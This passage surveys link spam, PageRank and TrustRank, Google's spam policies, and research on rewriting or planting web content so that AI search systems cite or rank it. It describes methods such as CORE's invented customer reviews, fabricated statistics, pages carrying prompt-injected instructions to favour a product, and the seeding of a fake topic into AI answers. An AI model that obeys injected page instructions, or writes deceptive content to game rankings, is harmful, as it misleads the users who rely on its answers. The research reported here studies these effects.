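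Resnick and Sami prove this in general. The limiter discards information of order at most log(n/c) from each honest rater. They also prove that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information of that order from every honest rater. A new expert and a lucky guesser look alike until they have answered many questions, so a system that restricts one has to restrict the other. No useful system of this kind can therefore withstand unlimited identities, because it would have to ignore honest raters completely.

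*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a different guarantee, for users who repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do. An honest user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on the number of users, and it grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the worst-case loss per interaction falls as users gain experience.

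The influence limiter does not fully prevent farming. If the system starts from 0.5 on a question whose answer is obvious, the first source to say 0.99 gets credit for a large improvement. A source can also copy an expert's forecast and submit it before the expert does. The measure of damage covers only the immediate change in a prediction, and Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker could use a rating to mislead the system about later items.

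A source may also earn its allowance honestly and then use it to lie. The limiter limits the harm to the good the source did earlier plus its starting allowance, even if the account has changed hands. But it measures harm and good in prediction errors, so unless the designer gives some errors more weight, a source could gain influence by improving predictions about films and use it to mislead people about a drug.

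## Search-engine optimisation and link manipulation

Website owners have been manipulating the signals that search engines use to rank pages since the 1990s. According to *Topical TrustRank* (2006), people usually look only at the first ten or so results, so a difference of a few places in the ranking can decide whether a shop gets visitors. Early search engines ranked pages mainly by their words, so site owners filled pages with popular search terms, sometimes a whole dictionary of them, a practice known as keyword stuffing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes how a pornography site could add thousands of keywords in invisible text so that it came up in searches on unrelated topics. Google's spam policies now forbid both keyword stuffing and hidden text.

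Some ranking methods rewarded outgoing links, which a site's owner controls, as well as incoming links, which looked harder to fake because they come from other people's pages. One such method, HITS (1999), gives each page two scores. A page is a good "hub" if it links to good "authorities", and a good authority if good hubs link to it. A spammer can therefore create a good hub by linking to famous sites, then promote his own pages by linking to them from it. HITS was reportedly unusable by 2007 because it was easy to spam.

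A link also doesn't always express approval. Kun (2011), in *A Bully By Any Other Name*, describes DecorMyEyes, an online shop whose owner mischarged customers and threatened those who complained. Customers posted angry reviews across the web. By Kun's account, the links in those reviews pushed the shop above the sunglasses designers' own websites in search results.

### PageRank and the link farm

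PageRank imagines someone clicking through the web at random. At each step, he follows a link on the current page with probability α, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time he spends there:

r(p) = α Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. The last term gives every page a minimum score, even if nobody links to it.

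A link farm collects these minimum scores. Suppose a spammer creates m helper pages that link only to a target page, and the target links back to all of them. Let t be the target's score and h each helper's score, both measured in units of the minimum. Then

h = 1 + 0.85t/m

t = 1 + 0.85mh

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = (0.85m + 1)/0.2775

With 100 helpers, the target scores about 310. Without links back to the helpers, it would score only 86. The average page scores at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, so the target has at least 46 times the average score with no links from outside the farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score, if the farm can't affect the links it receives from outside.

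Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman, who proved the theorem about symmetric functions, later estimated how far Sybil pages could raise a page in PageRank's order. The number of places a page gains depends on where it starts, because scores on the web are very unequal. In the 2003 data that Gyöngyi and his co-authors used for TrustRank, the top 86 of 31 million sites had 5% of the total score, the same share as the bottom 5 million. On those figures, a spammer would need up to 39,000 helper sites to match the average site in the top 86, and up to 5,000 to match the average of the next 665. But a single helper would lift his site above the 13 million that had no incoming links.

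### Restarting at trusted pages

The farm works because the random jumps can land on its helpers. Suppose they can land only on a few trusted pages, the seeds. The helpers then have no score of their own. If genuine links bring the target 10 points, the equations become

h = 0.85t/m

t = 10 + 0.85mh

and the target scores 10/0.2775, or about 36, however many helpers it has. Adding helpers no longer pays, but the target still multiplies any genuine incoming link by about 3.6. One helper is enough for this, just as one extra identity was enough for Mark under personalised PageRank.

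Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, measure how well a ranking algorithm resists spam. In their model, a spammer can create pages for free and take over existing pages at a price, but he cannot take over trusted pages. They compare the share of the total score he captures with his spending as a share of the combined price of all untrusted pages. If an algorithm's resistance is 0.5, there are prices at which capturing 10% of the score always costs at least 5% of that combined price. A search engine can influence these prices, for instance by having somebody monitor a valuable page.

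Ordinary PageRank and all other algorithms that ignore the trusted pages have zero resistance to spam. A spammer can copy the whole web, as in the symmetry theorem, and capture half the total score at no cost. An algorithm that scores only the trusted pages is impossible to spam, but it amounts to the designer's list of good sources.

Restarting every walk at one trusted page resists spam well but distorts the ranking. With the usual 15% chance of a restart, that page receives at least 15% of the total score, however obscure it is, and nearby pages also score too high. Farach-Colton and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation from several trusted pages and give each page its lowest score, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. A trusted page gets its inflated score only in the run that restarts there, so using the lowest score removes most of the distortion.

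Using the minimum with ten trusted pages could make the ranking about 30 times less resistant to manipulation than using one trusted page. The accuracy guarantee also requires walks that spread quickly through the web and have a small chance of restarting. The error bound grows with that chance and with the logarithm of the number of pages, so with a 15% chance of restarting, it guarantees little accuracy for a web of millions of pages.

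### How TrustRank chose its seeds

TrustRank is PageRank with its random jumps restricted to a set of hand-checked seed pages. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Trust weakens with every step away from a seed. Each page also divides its trust among the pages it links to, because someone who adds hundreds of links has probably checked each one less carefully.

Spammers can still get links from good pages. They can post links on unmoderated message boards or build what Gyöngyi and his co-authors call a honey pot. This is a set of useful pages, such as copies of software documentation, with hidden links to spam. People who link to the useful pages unknowingly raise the spam's score.

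Gyöngyi and his co-authors tested TrustRank on the sites in the AltaVista search engine's index from August 2003. They chose the seeds in four steps:

1. They reversed every link and ran PageRank, which finds sites from which a walker can reach many others. They kept the top 25,000.
2. Many of these were spam sites that had copied the Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites. The researchers removed every site that was missing from the major web directories, which left about 7,900.
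3. Gyöngyi examined the top 1,250 by hand.
4. He kept 178 sites that were free of spam and had a clearly identifiable authority behind them, such as a government body, an educational institution or a company.

The second step relied on the judgments of the people who compiled the directories. The researchers also required each site to have an identifiable authority behind it, because they expected such sites to stay reliable for longer. This requirement probably excluded good sites run by private individuals.

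Gyöngyi judged both the seeds and the results. He had learned to recognise spam by watching experts, and he did the evaluation himself because it took weeks and he could not find an expert with the time. The paper acknowledges the risk of bias.

For the evaluation, the team sorted all the sites by PageRank, cut the list into 20 groups with equal total scores and drew 50 sites from each. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable and 135 of those were spam. Gyöngyi could not judge another 43, mostly East Asian sites that he needed a translation to read.

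Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. Grouping the sites by TrustRank instead left virtually no spam in the top five groups. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by an average of seven groups, while good sites mostly kept their positions.

TrustRank was less useful further down the list. Of the sampled sites in its top ten groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups missed 45% of the good sites. The 13 million sites without incoming links all scored zero, so TrustRank could not separate good new sites from spam. The researchers considered this a minor problem because search engines rarely showed such sites. An AI system that answers questions about obscure topics may need such sites more.

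### Alliances between link farms

Two spammers can raise both their scores without creating any new pages. Suppose each has a target and 100 helpers, so that each target scores 310 alone. They now remove the links from the targets to the helpers and have the targets link only to each other. Each target's score becomes

(0.85 × 100 + 0.7225 × 100)/0.2775 + 1/0.15 ≈ 573

The total score of all 202 pages stays the same, but the targets no longer pass part of their score to the helpers, which nobody wanted to promote. Each helper falls from about 3.6 to the minimum of 1, and the targets keep the difference.

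In larger alliances, members' interests can conflict. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores of ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 helpers each. If every target linked to all the others, all ten gained, and the smallest farm gained most. If the targets formed a ring, each linking only to the next, the largest farm's target scored less than it would have alone. Its owner would do better to leave, or to make the others pay for it to stay. In a fully connected alliance, a newcomer benefits every existing member only if its farm is at least about as large as the average member's.

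One way to detect these structures is to look for suspiciously many pages with exactly the same number of links, which computer-generated farms often contain. Another method compares the total PageRank of a group of pages with the PageRank that flows in from outside. The total can be at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times the inflow, and a group close to this limit may be colluding. But bloggers who often link to one another can produce the same pattern.

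Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also describe "spam mass", the share of a page's score that disappears when random jumps can land only on known good pages. If the target with 100 helpers also has genuine links worth 10 points, its ordinary score is about 346, with 310 from the farm and 36 from the genuine links, whose value the farm multiplies. Restricting the jumps to good pages leaves only the 36, so the target's spam mass is about 90%. In a test on AltaVista's data, the method flagged 25,000 sites, and about 95% of them were the targets of very large farms. A spammer can reduce a page's spam mass by buying links from reputable sites.

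### Paid links, borrowed reputations and Google's rules

A paid link on a reputable site looks genuine in all of these calculations. Google forbids buying or selling links to influence rankings, whether the seller receives money, a free product or a link in return. Advertisers may pay for links if the code carries a "nofollow" or "sponsored" tag, which marks them as ineligible for ranking credit. A site owner who is selling ranking credit has an incentive to omit the tag, so Google has to find these links by other means.

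A spammer can avoid dealing with other site owners by running a private blog network, a group of sites that look like independent blogs but exist to link to the same target. It is a link farm with varied designs and plausible articles. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had expected spammers to accept somewhat lower scores for less regular structures that were harder to detect. Google's rules forbid creating low-value content mainly to manipulate links.

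Many such networks use expired domains, web addresses whose owners have stopped paying for them. Other sites may still link to the old address, so the buyer gets endorsements that the previous owner earned. In March 2024, Google (2024) announced a policy against buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little value. Its example is a former medical site that now hosts low-quality casino pages. Google still allows people to use an old domain for an original site that serves its readers.

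Buyers also have trouble knowing what a domain is worth. Several companies sell "authority" scores for websites, but Google says these do not correspond to any of its own signals.

Google announced a second policy on the same day, against "scaled content abuse", or producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. An earlier rule had covered automatically generated content. The new one applies whether people, machines or both produced the pages, because Google cannot always tell whether low-quality text came from automation alone. Publishers therefore cannot evade it as easily by having someone lightly edit a machine's output. But to apply the rule, Google has to infer the publisher's purpose.

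The third policy, against site reputation abuse, took effect on 5 May 2024. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. This helps an established medical site publish new advice quickly, but it also means a casino promoter can pay to put a page there and benefit from the reputation the site earned with its medical articles.

The 2024 policy covered third-party pages that a site published with little or no oversight in order to manipulate rankings. It left room for ordinary advertising aimed at a publication's own readers, and for coupon pages if the publisher was closely involved in producing them. In its current guidance, Google describes what its human reviewers look for:

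- whether the page's design matches the rest of the site;
- whether its quality is noticeably lower;
- who claims responsibility for it;
- whether the same text appears on other sites.

None of these is decisive alone. Google would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business site if its text was copied from a marketplace and readers could not reach it from the site's menus. It would probably allow a freelancer's original cooking articles on a news site, even if they contained links that earn commission, as long as the site clearly took editorial responsibility for them.

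The European Commission has opened an investigation into Google's site reputation policy. Google objected to the investigation in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, and has since extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers.

Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from Google's results. If a human reviewer imposes the penalty, Google notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration. Google also threatens wider penalties against owners who move the same content to a new subdomain or site, which could otherwise let them avoid the original penalty.

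### How much spam still ranks

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the top 20 results for 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected the results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks a fixed collection of pages using only their text.

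The table's first column gives the share of results with affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission when readers click or buy. For the other two columns, the researchers sorted the sites that appeared most often into categories. "Review farms" publish shallow product lists in bulk alongside some editorial content, while "spam" sites have no real editorial content.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Review farms among frequent sites | Spam among frequent sites |
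|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 16% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 15% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 15% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 10% | 3% |

Only about 2% of the pages in ChatNoir's whole collection had affiliate links. Publishers have no reason to optimise their pages for ChatNoir, which may be why its simple method returned less spam than the commercial engines. But its collection is smaller, and it was also worse at finding reviews, which made up 39% of its results, compared with 54% of Google's.

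Bevendorff and colleagues found that higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and used more repetitive language. An affiliate link doesn't make a review dishonest, and these averages over thousands of pages cannot predict where a particular page will rank. The researchers also cite a study of medical websites in which users saw less expertise in the more heavily optimised pages. This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's theory that optimisation can hide quality.

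Spam sites often vanished from Google's results within two weeks of an update, but pages with many affiliate links slowly regained ground before the next one. Even so, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. In Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though it remained high. Over the year, the text of the results became more repetitive in all three engines.

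Archived copies suggested that new owners or hackers had taken over some of the spam sites, and others began as apparently legitimate review sites before switching to spam. Both patterns exploit an established reputation. The measurements ended before Google's 2024 policies, so they can't show whether those policies worked. They also cover only product reviews, where commissions make manipulation unusually profitable, so spam may be less common in other kinds of search.

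### When publishers respond to the ranking

Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, ordering pages by how likely they are to be relevant. This is sensible if the pages stay the same. In 2017 Ran Ben-Basat, Moshe Tennenholtz and Oren Kurland used game theory to study what happens when authors change their pages to rank higher. They proved that ranking by estimated relevance can then be suboptimal for users, and that adding randomness sometimes serves them better.

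This can happen even without spam. In a simple example, 60 of every 100 people searching for vacuum cleaner reviews want a cordless model and 40 want a robot. They read only the first result. Clara has time to write one page. A page about one type would be worth 1 point to each reader who wants that type and nothing to the others, while a page covering both would be worth 0.45 points to every reader. Ben knows only about robots, and his page is worth 0.4 points to each reader who wants one.

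If the search engine always puts the more useful page first, Clara should cover both types. Her page then ranks above Ben's in every search and gets all 100 readers, who receive 45 points in total. If she wrote only about cordless models, she would lose the 40 searches for robot models to Ben.

Now suppose the search engine puts Clara's page first with a probability of 50% plus half the difference between the two pages' usefulness. If both pages are useless for a search, each comes first half the time. The table shows how many readers Clara can expect.

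| Clara's page | More useful page first | Random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless only | 60 | 72 |
| Robots only | 70 | 62 |
| Both | 100 | 64.5 |

Under the random rule, she does best by writing a thorough page about cordless models. The 60 people who want one always see her page first and receive 60 points. The other 40, who want a robot, see Ben's page 70% of the time, which adds about 11 points. Users receive 71 points instead of 45, although 12 of those 40 now get a useless page.

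Once Clara has written the cordless page, the search engine could raise the total to 76 by putting the more useful page first again. But Clara would then return to the combined page, and the total would fall back to 45. The search engine therefore has to commit to a ranking that looks worse on existing pages, just as Frankel and Kartik's designer has to keep a signal's weight below the level that best fits current data. A company that tests each ranking change only on existing pages would reject the random rule.

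## Rewriting pages so that AI systems cite them

Even if a page ranks well in a search, the language model that writes the answer may not cite it. Site owners can reword a page in minutes without anybody's cooperation, so wording is probably the easiest signal for them to manipulate. Researchers have tested how much rewording helps, first with fixed rewriting rules and later with programs that learn which wording a particular system tends to cite.

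### The first experiments

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative-engine optimisation" in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions and saved the text of Google's top five results for each. GPT-3.5, now long out of date, answered 1,000 of these questions from the saved pages and cited them. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and generated the answers again.

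They measured each page's share of the answer by counting the words in the sentences that cited it, giving more weight to earlier sentences. In an answer of n sentences, the sentence in position k had a weight of e^(−k/n), and they scaled the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose an answer has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page. Each page has 25% of the words, but after weighting, the page cited first has a 35% share and the page cited last has 17%.

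| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Keywords from the question | 17.7% |
| Unusual words | 20.5% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% |
| References to sources | 24.6% |
| Smoother prose | 24.7% |
| Statistics | 25.2% |
| Quotations | 27.2% |

Quotations raised a page's share by 41%, but Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, points out that this figure applies only to pages the model has already been given. It doesn't measure whether a search would find those pages or whether anyone would click on them. Marketers often repeat the result as a promise that GEO increases visibility by 40%. Aggarwal and his co-authors also tried their methods on Perplexity, a commercial AI search system, where quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.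 But they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

In another test, Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once. Adding references raised the fifth-ranked Google result's share of the answer by 115.1%, while the top result's share fell by 30.3%. They saw this as an opportunity for small publishers. The percentages make the change look more lopsided than it is, because a page in fifth place usually starts with a small share. If the top page started with 40% of the answer and the fifth with 8%, the top page would lose about 12 points and the fifth would gain about 9, leaving the top page with the larger share.

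The rewriting did not have to be truthful. In one published example, the model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about robots at work. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, later used the same method to add statistics to 80 product descriptions. An automatic checker found that all 80 contained numbers the product's specifications did not support, such as an 18% improvement in heat retention. Inventing a statistic is no harder for a language model than writing a real one, so this signal fails the condition that faking must be harder than being honest.

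In another early experiment, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested which pages' conclusions models adopt when the evidence conflicts. According to Martinez, they altered individual features of the pages and found that models strongly favoured text that explicitly addressed the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to associate with credibility, often mattered less. This is compatible with the finding that references increase a page's share of the answer, since an answer can discuss a page at length without adopting its conclusion.

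Vishwakarma and colleagues also isolated single features in their two-page contests with newer models. Each pair of product reviews differed in only one of 18 features, and all the brand names were invented. Across 252,000 trials, relevance and position had the largest effects. In all six models, the estimated odds favoured the review listed first by more than 1,000 to 1.

Confident wording beat hedged wording, with odds of about 5 to 1 for GPT-5.2. Headings and bullet points hardly mattered. An overly promotional tone reliably hurt a page with no more than three of the six models. Writers can therefore expect to benefit from deleting honest doubts and may not be penalised for adding sales talk.

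### Tests that found little or no effect

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewriting methods on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. Three of its six subject areas involved recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and the other three involved answering questions from general web pages, news and debates. The study measured how many places a document moved up in the order in which the answer cited its sources.

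With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant improvement, none of them in question answering. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no combination did. The best result came from placing a summary for the model at the top of retail descriptions, which moved them up by an average of 0.36 places. Of these descriptions, 61% stayed where they were, 26% rose and 13% fell. Adding statistics moved documents down by about half a place for web questions and 0.8 places for debates.

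Putting an unaltered document first in the list given to the model worked much better than rewriting it. The document gained 2.77 places for retail goods and 0.87 for web questions. Since the search and reranking stages determine that order, Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO still matters more than rewriting for the model.

They attribute the difference from Aggarwal's results to the choice of measure, because a page can fill more of an answer without being cited any earlier. That probably explains only part of the difference. Aggarwal and colleagues found almost the same gains whether or not they gave extra weight to early sentences, although both of their measures give higher scores for length. The two teams also used different models and documents.

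### Optimisers that learn from the system

Several newer methods learn a particular system's preferences from its choices, rather than applying a fixed recipe to every system. AutoGEO compares large numbers of pages, has a language model summarise the system's preferences as rules, and rewrites pages to follow those rules. AgenticGEO trains a model to predict the system's preferences, so it can try many strategies without querying the system each time. E-GEO works on product listings and repeatedly revises the instructions it gives the rewriting model. Martinez reports that ten of the fifteen recipes E-GEO started with had no effect or did harm, while the revised instructions performed better.

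Publishers also don't know exactly what people will ask, so IF-GEO optimises a page for several related questions at once. But *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most research in this area assumes that rewriting a page doesn't change which pages are retrieved.

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a method for promoting products by trial and error. A program adds a passage to a product's description, asks the target system to rank the competing products, and revises the passage until the ranking is close to the intended one. The program needs no access to the system's inner workings. In one version, the passage is an argument a shopper might make for choosing the product. In another, it reads like a customer's review, although no customer wrote it.

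The team tested CORE on ProductBench, which has 200 products in each of 15 categories. For each product, they took the top ten results from Amazon's search and tried to promote the one in last place. Without CORE, that product never reached the top five, because the models mostly kept Amazon's order. With the best version of CORE, it reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%, averaged over four models. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to arguments, while Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 responded more to invented reviews.

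Jin and colleagues gave the product descriptions directly to the models, whereas Kong and colleagues tested CORE and four other methods on a live website. Kong's team invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, one with the original text and five with rewritten versions. All six described a product with the same specifications and almost the same price. The team asked three commercial systems to open the pages and rank the products. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

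| System | Original text ranked first | CORE's text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 2.5% | 76.3% |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 10.0% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (given the text directly) | 44.9% | 2.6% |

Unlike the other three systems, Claude most often chose the original and ranked CORE's version near last, at an average of 5.56 out of 6. Text that raises a page's rank with one model can therefore lower it with another. Even the three systems that usually preferred CORE's version agreed with one another on the winner for only 49% to 66% of brands.

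The table may overstate CORE's effectiveness. Before the test, Kong and colleagues, three of whom also developed CORE, tuned its text further using ChatGPT's own rankings. They also gave the systems the addresses of all six pages. When they gave ChatGPT only the address of the brand's main page and left it to open the product pages from there, CORE's share of first places fell to 46.3%.

The Gemini result is also fragile. With equal prices and the pages in random order, CORE came first for 82.5% of brands. In two other runs with fixed orders, it came first for only 23.8% and 28.8%. Position alone can't explain the drop, because CORE's page was last in one of those orders and first in the other.

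### Why pages go uncited

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, started from pages that a system had retrieved but not cited. They compared 949 of these with pages that the system did cite for the same question. A language model looked for problems in a set order and recorded the earliest one it found:

- 65.5% of the uncited pages did not contain what the question asked for, such as a page on British tax deadlines retrieved for a question about American ones.
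- 23.6% had technical faults. For example, a script might have to load the text, or menus might swamp it.
- 5.4% contained the answer but presented it badly.
- 5.5% had no fault of their own. The system might have cut off the relevant passage to save space or preferred a better-known source, such as Wikipedia.

Three people checked 100 of the comparisons, and their labels matched the model's 84% of the time. If the proportions are roughly right, style and layout explain few failures, although much GEO advice focuses on them. A publisher can fix most of the problems honestly, by answering the question or repairing the page's code, but a dishonest publisher can make up an answer instead.

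Tian and colleagues built AgentGEO, a program that diagnoses why a page was not cited, makes a small edit and tests the page again. They tuned each of 204 pages on 20 questions and tested it on 40 others. In the main test, AgentGEO raised the share of questions for which the AI system cited the page from 56.6% to 79.5%, compared with 68.8% for AutoGEO. AgentGEO changed about 5% of the text, while the other methods changed about 25% on average. In a separate comparison by topic, AutoGEO lowered citation rates in five of ten topics, especially those where the original pages already did well.

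The team also put edited and original pages online and told ChatGPT to read them. Across 160 questions, it cited the edited pages 48% of the time and the originals 39%.

AgentGEO's small edits preserve most of a page, but the team's faithfulness measures only check how closely the new text resembles the old, so they can't show whether the added details are true. In one case, the program expanded a university's page about a machine-learning course with descriptions, prerequisites and learning outcomes. If the university had not supplied these details, a reader would have no reason to trust them.

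The system cited Coursera, a large platform for online courses, instead of the university. Tian and colleagues found 163 questions in the tuning set for which no edit led to a citation. They suspect the system preferred sources with established reputations. A publisher in that position may gain more by placing material on a site the system already favours.

### Surviving the search stage

Most of these experiments guarantee that the model will read the rewritten page, but *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) does not. It runs 2,700 test questions through a search system built over 171,003 web documents. BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by the query words they contain, retrieves the candidates. A reranker then reorders them, and a language model writes an answer from the best ones.

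For each question, the team picked a page that had reached the language model, rewrote it without using the question, returned it to the index and ran the search again. According to Martinez's summary, rewriting the main text reduced a page's presence by about 9% in the first 20 search results and by 16% in the top ten after reranking. Citations fell by 6%, and AutoGEO could cause larger losses. A likely reason is that a rewrite may replace words the search was matching.

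The losses were smaller when the team also optimised titles, headings, descriptions and the labels that describe a page's content to search engines. A method that adjusted the rewriting to each stage performed best. The study's design may exaggerate the harm, because every test page had already reached the language model. Rewriting could therefore remove a page from the search results but not add one that the search had missed.

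Tian and colleagues ran a smaller retrieval test and got the opposite result. They used BM25 to choose the pages the model would read and multiplied two probabilities:

P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited, if retrieved)

When 50 documents competed for ten places in the search results, AgentGEO raised a page's chance of being retrieved from 51.7% to 67.4%. The chance that a retrieved page was cited rose only from 85.2% to 89.4%. Overall, the system cited the page for 59.8% of questions, up from 43.6%, mostly because the search found the page more often. AgentGEO keeps most of the original wording and adds missing information, which probably brings in more of the words people search for. It had also worked through similar questions beforehand, whereas Kim and colleagues gave their rewriting methods none.

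Keyword stuffing has had mixed results with models that receive the page directly. It lowered a page's share of the answer in Aggarwal's experiment but raised the citation rate from 56.6% to 62.4% in Tian's main test, so a language model does not reliably filter out old-fashioned spam. In 2026, Chen and co-authors (a different team from the one behind *Navigating the Shift*) reported that AI search systems do filter out classical black-hat SEO, which breaks search engines' rules. They found that content aimed at the model that writes the answer still worked.

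There is little evidence from ordinary websites. Martinez describes a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki of a site that optimised some of its pages for AI answers. Visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the untouched pages also rose, to 3.5 times theirs, as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that optimisation multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.54. A stricter check against other dates could not rule out chance. None of the studies Martinez reviewed showed that optimisation has a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether AI systems find a page.

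Publishers who experiment on live systems face the same difficulty. In a study by Schulte and colleagues, which Martinez also describes, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of repeated runs. Across four systems, the sources cited for the same question changed considerably even within a day. A publisher who edits a page and checks one answer may mistake random variation for success. The researchers suggest starting with seven or eight repetitions per question, which makes trial and error slower and more expensive.

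### When every competitor optimises

A page can gain a larger share of an answer only if other pages lose some of theirs. In Aggarwal's experiment, smoother prose raised a page's share by 28% when the four competing pages were left unchanged. When all five pages had smoother prose, no page's share rose by more than 5.2% or fell by more than 4.4%.

Puerto and colleagues took the two best rewriting methods in retail goods and video games and increased the number of documents using them from one to all ten. The average gain per rewritten document fell steadily towards zero. Some of this decline is arithmetic, since a document in a fixed list can move up only if another moves down. But early adopters gained at the expense of those who had not yet changed their pages.

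Suppose ten sites split 100 citations a month equally, each citation is worth $5, and rewriting costs a site $10 a month. If one site rewrites its page and gains five citations, it earns an extra $15 after costs. If all ten rewrite, each still gets ten citations but has $10 less. A site that then stops might lose five citations, worth $25, to save $10, so all ten keep paying.

Kong and colleagues' test suggests how much a site can lose by not rewriting its pages. Against five rewritten versions of the same product page, the original had an average rank, from 1 (best) to 6, of 5.28 on ChatGPT, 5.84 on Grok and 4.88 on Gemini. But its average rank on Claude was 1.85, so a publisher who cared only about Claude would have done better to leave the page unchanged.

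Competition can do more damage when sources attack the system directly. Nestaas and colleagues studied pages containing instructions meant to make the model favour one product over its rivals. This differs from persuasive wording because the model should use a page as evidence, not follow instructions in it. Martinez reports that such attacks raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, and the selection rate of some software plugins by a factor of up to 7.2.

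Puerto and colleagues describe the resulting contest as a prisoners' dilemma: each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had attacked. For example, two camera makers might each have a 40% chance of being recommended. If only one attacks, its chance might rise to 60% while the other's falls to 15%. If both attack, the conflicting instructions might spoil the answer and leave each with 25%. Each maker therefore does better by attacking, which raises its chance from 40% to 60% if the other doesn't attack and from 15% to 25% if the other does.

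According to Martinez, Hu (2025) modelled such attacks as a game that sellers play indefinitely and looked for conditions under which they would cooperate. In such games, the threat of retaliation can keep players cooperating. But to retaliate, a seller has to notice an attack and know who made it, which is difficult when hundreds of sites compete and each sees only the final answer.

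## Placing content where AI search systems look

Instead of rewriting its course page, the university that kept losing to Coursera could have described the course on a site that the AI system already cited. A publisher who does this has to choose a site and a topic. The site matters because each AI system cites some sites far more than others, and the topic matters because a page with few competitors is easier to retrieve.

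### Sites that AI systems cite and strangers can post on

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University put the same 120 questions to ten AI search systems, four from the English-language web and six from the Chinese. They collected 17,211 citations and measured which sites each system cited most. Reddit was the most-cited site on Grok and Google's AI search, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT. Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by Baidu, supplied a fifth of the citations in Baidu's own system, Wenxin, and none in the other nine. On average, two systems shared only about seven of their twenty most-cited sites.

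Some systems cite their owners' sites much more than other systems do. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from other systems. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's sites, also about 14 times their share elsewhere. The companies may have chosen to favour their own sites, or may find them easier to search.

A site that AI systems prefer to cite is useful to outsiders only if they can publish there. On average, eight of each system's ten most-cited sites accept posts from ordinary users. The share of cited pages written by ordinary users may be lower, since a link to YouTube may lead to a broadcaster's channel.

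To find out how hard it is to post, the team tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both steps, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or showed no delay. A low-barrier platform is one where a new account can publish quickly and with little review. Some popular sites are harder to post on. Reddit's communities expect a history of activity and often delete newcomers' posts, Toutiao requires at least 1,000 followers, and Yahoo publishes only its media partners.

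### Getting invented topics into answers

The Fudan team then made up the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to improve spacecraft fuel tanks, and published articles about it on nine platforms that the AI systems often cited. The articles contained invented names and figures that the team could look for in the systems' answers. Within seven days, eight of the ten systems had cited at least one article. Nobody had written about the protocol before, so the team's posts must have caused the citations.

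The team did the same for an invented keyboard and for the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. The percentages in the table cover only answers given from the day a system first cited an article on the topic.

| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Answers with a citation | Answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
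| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

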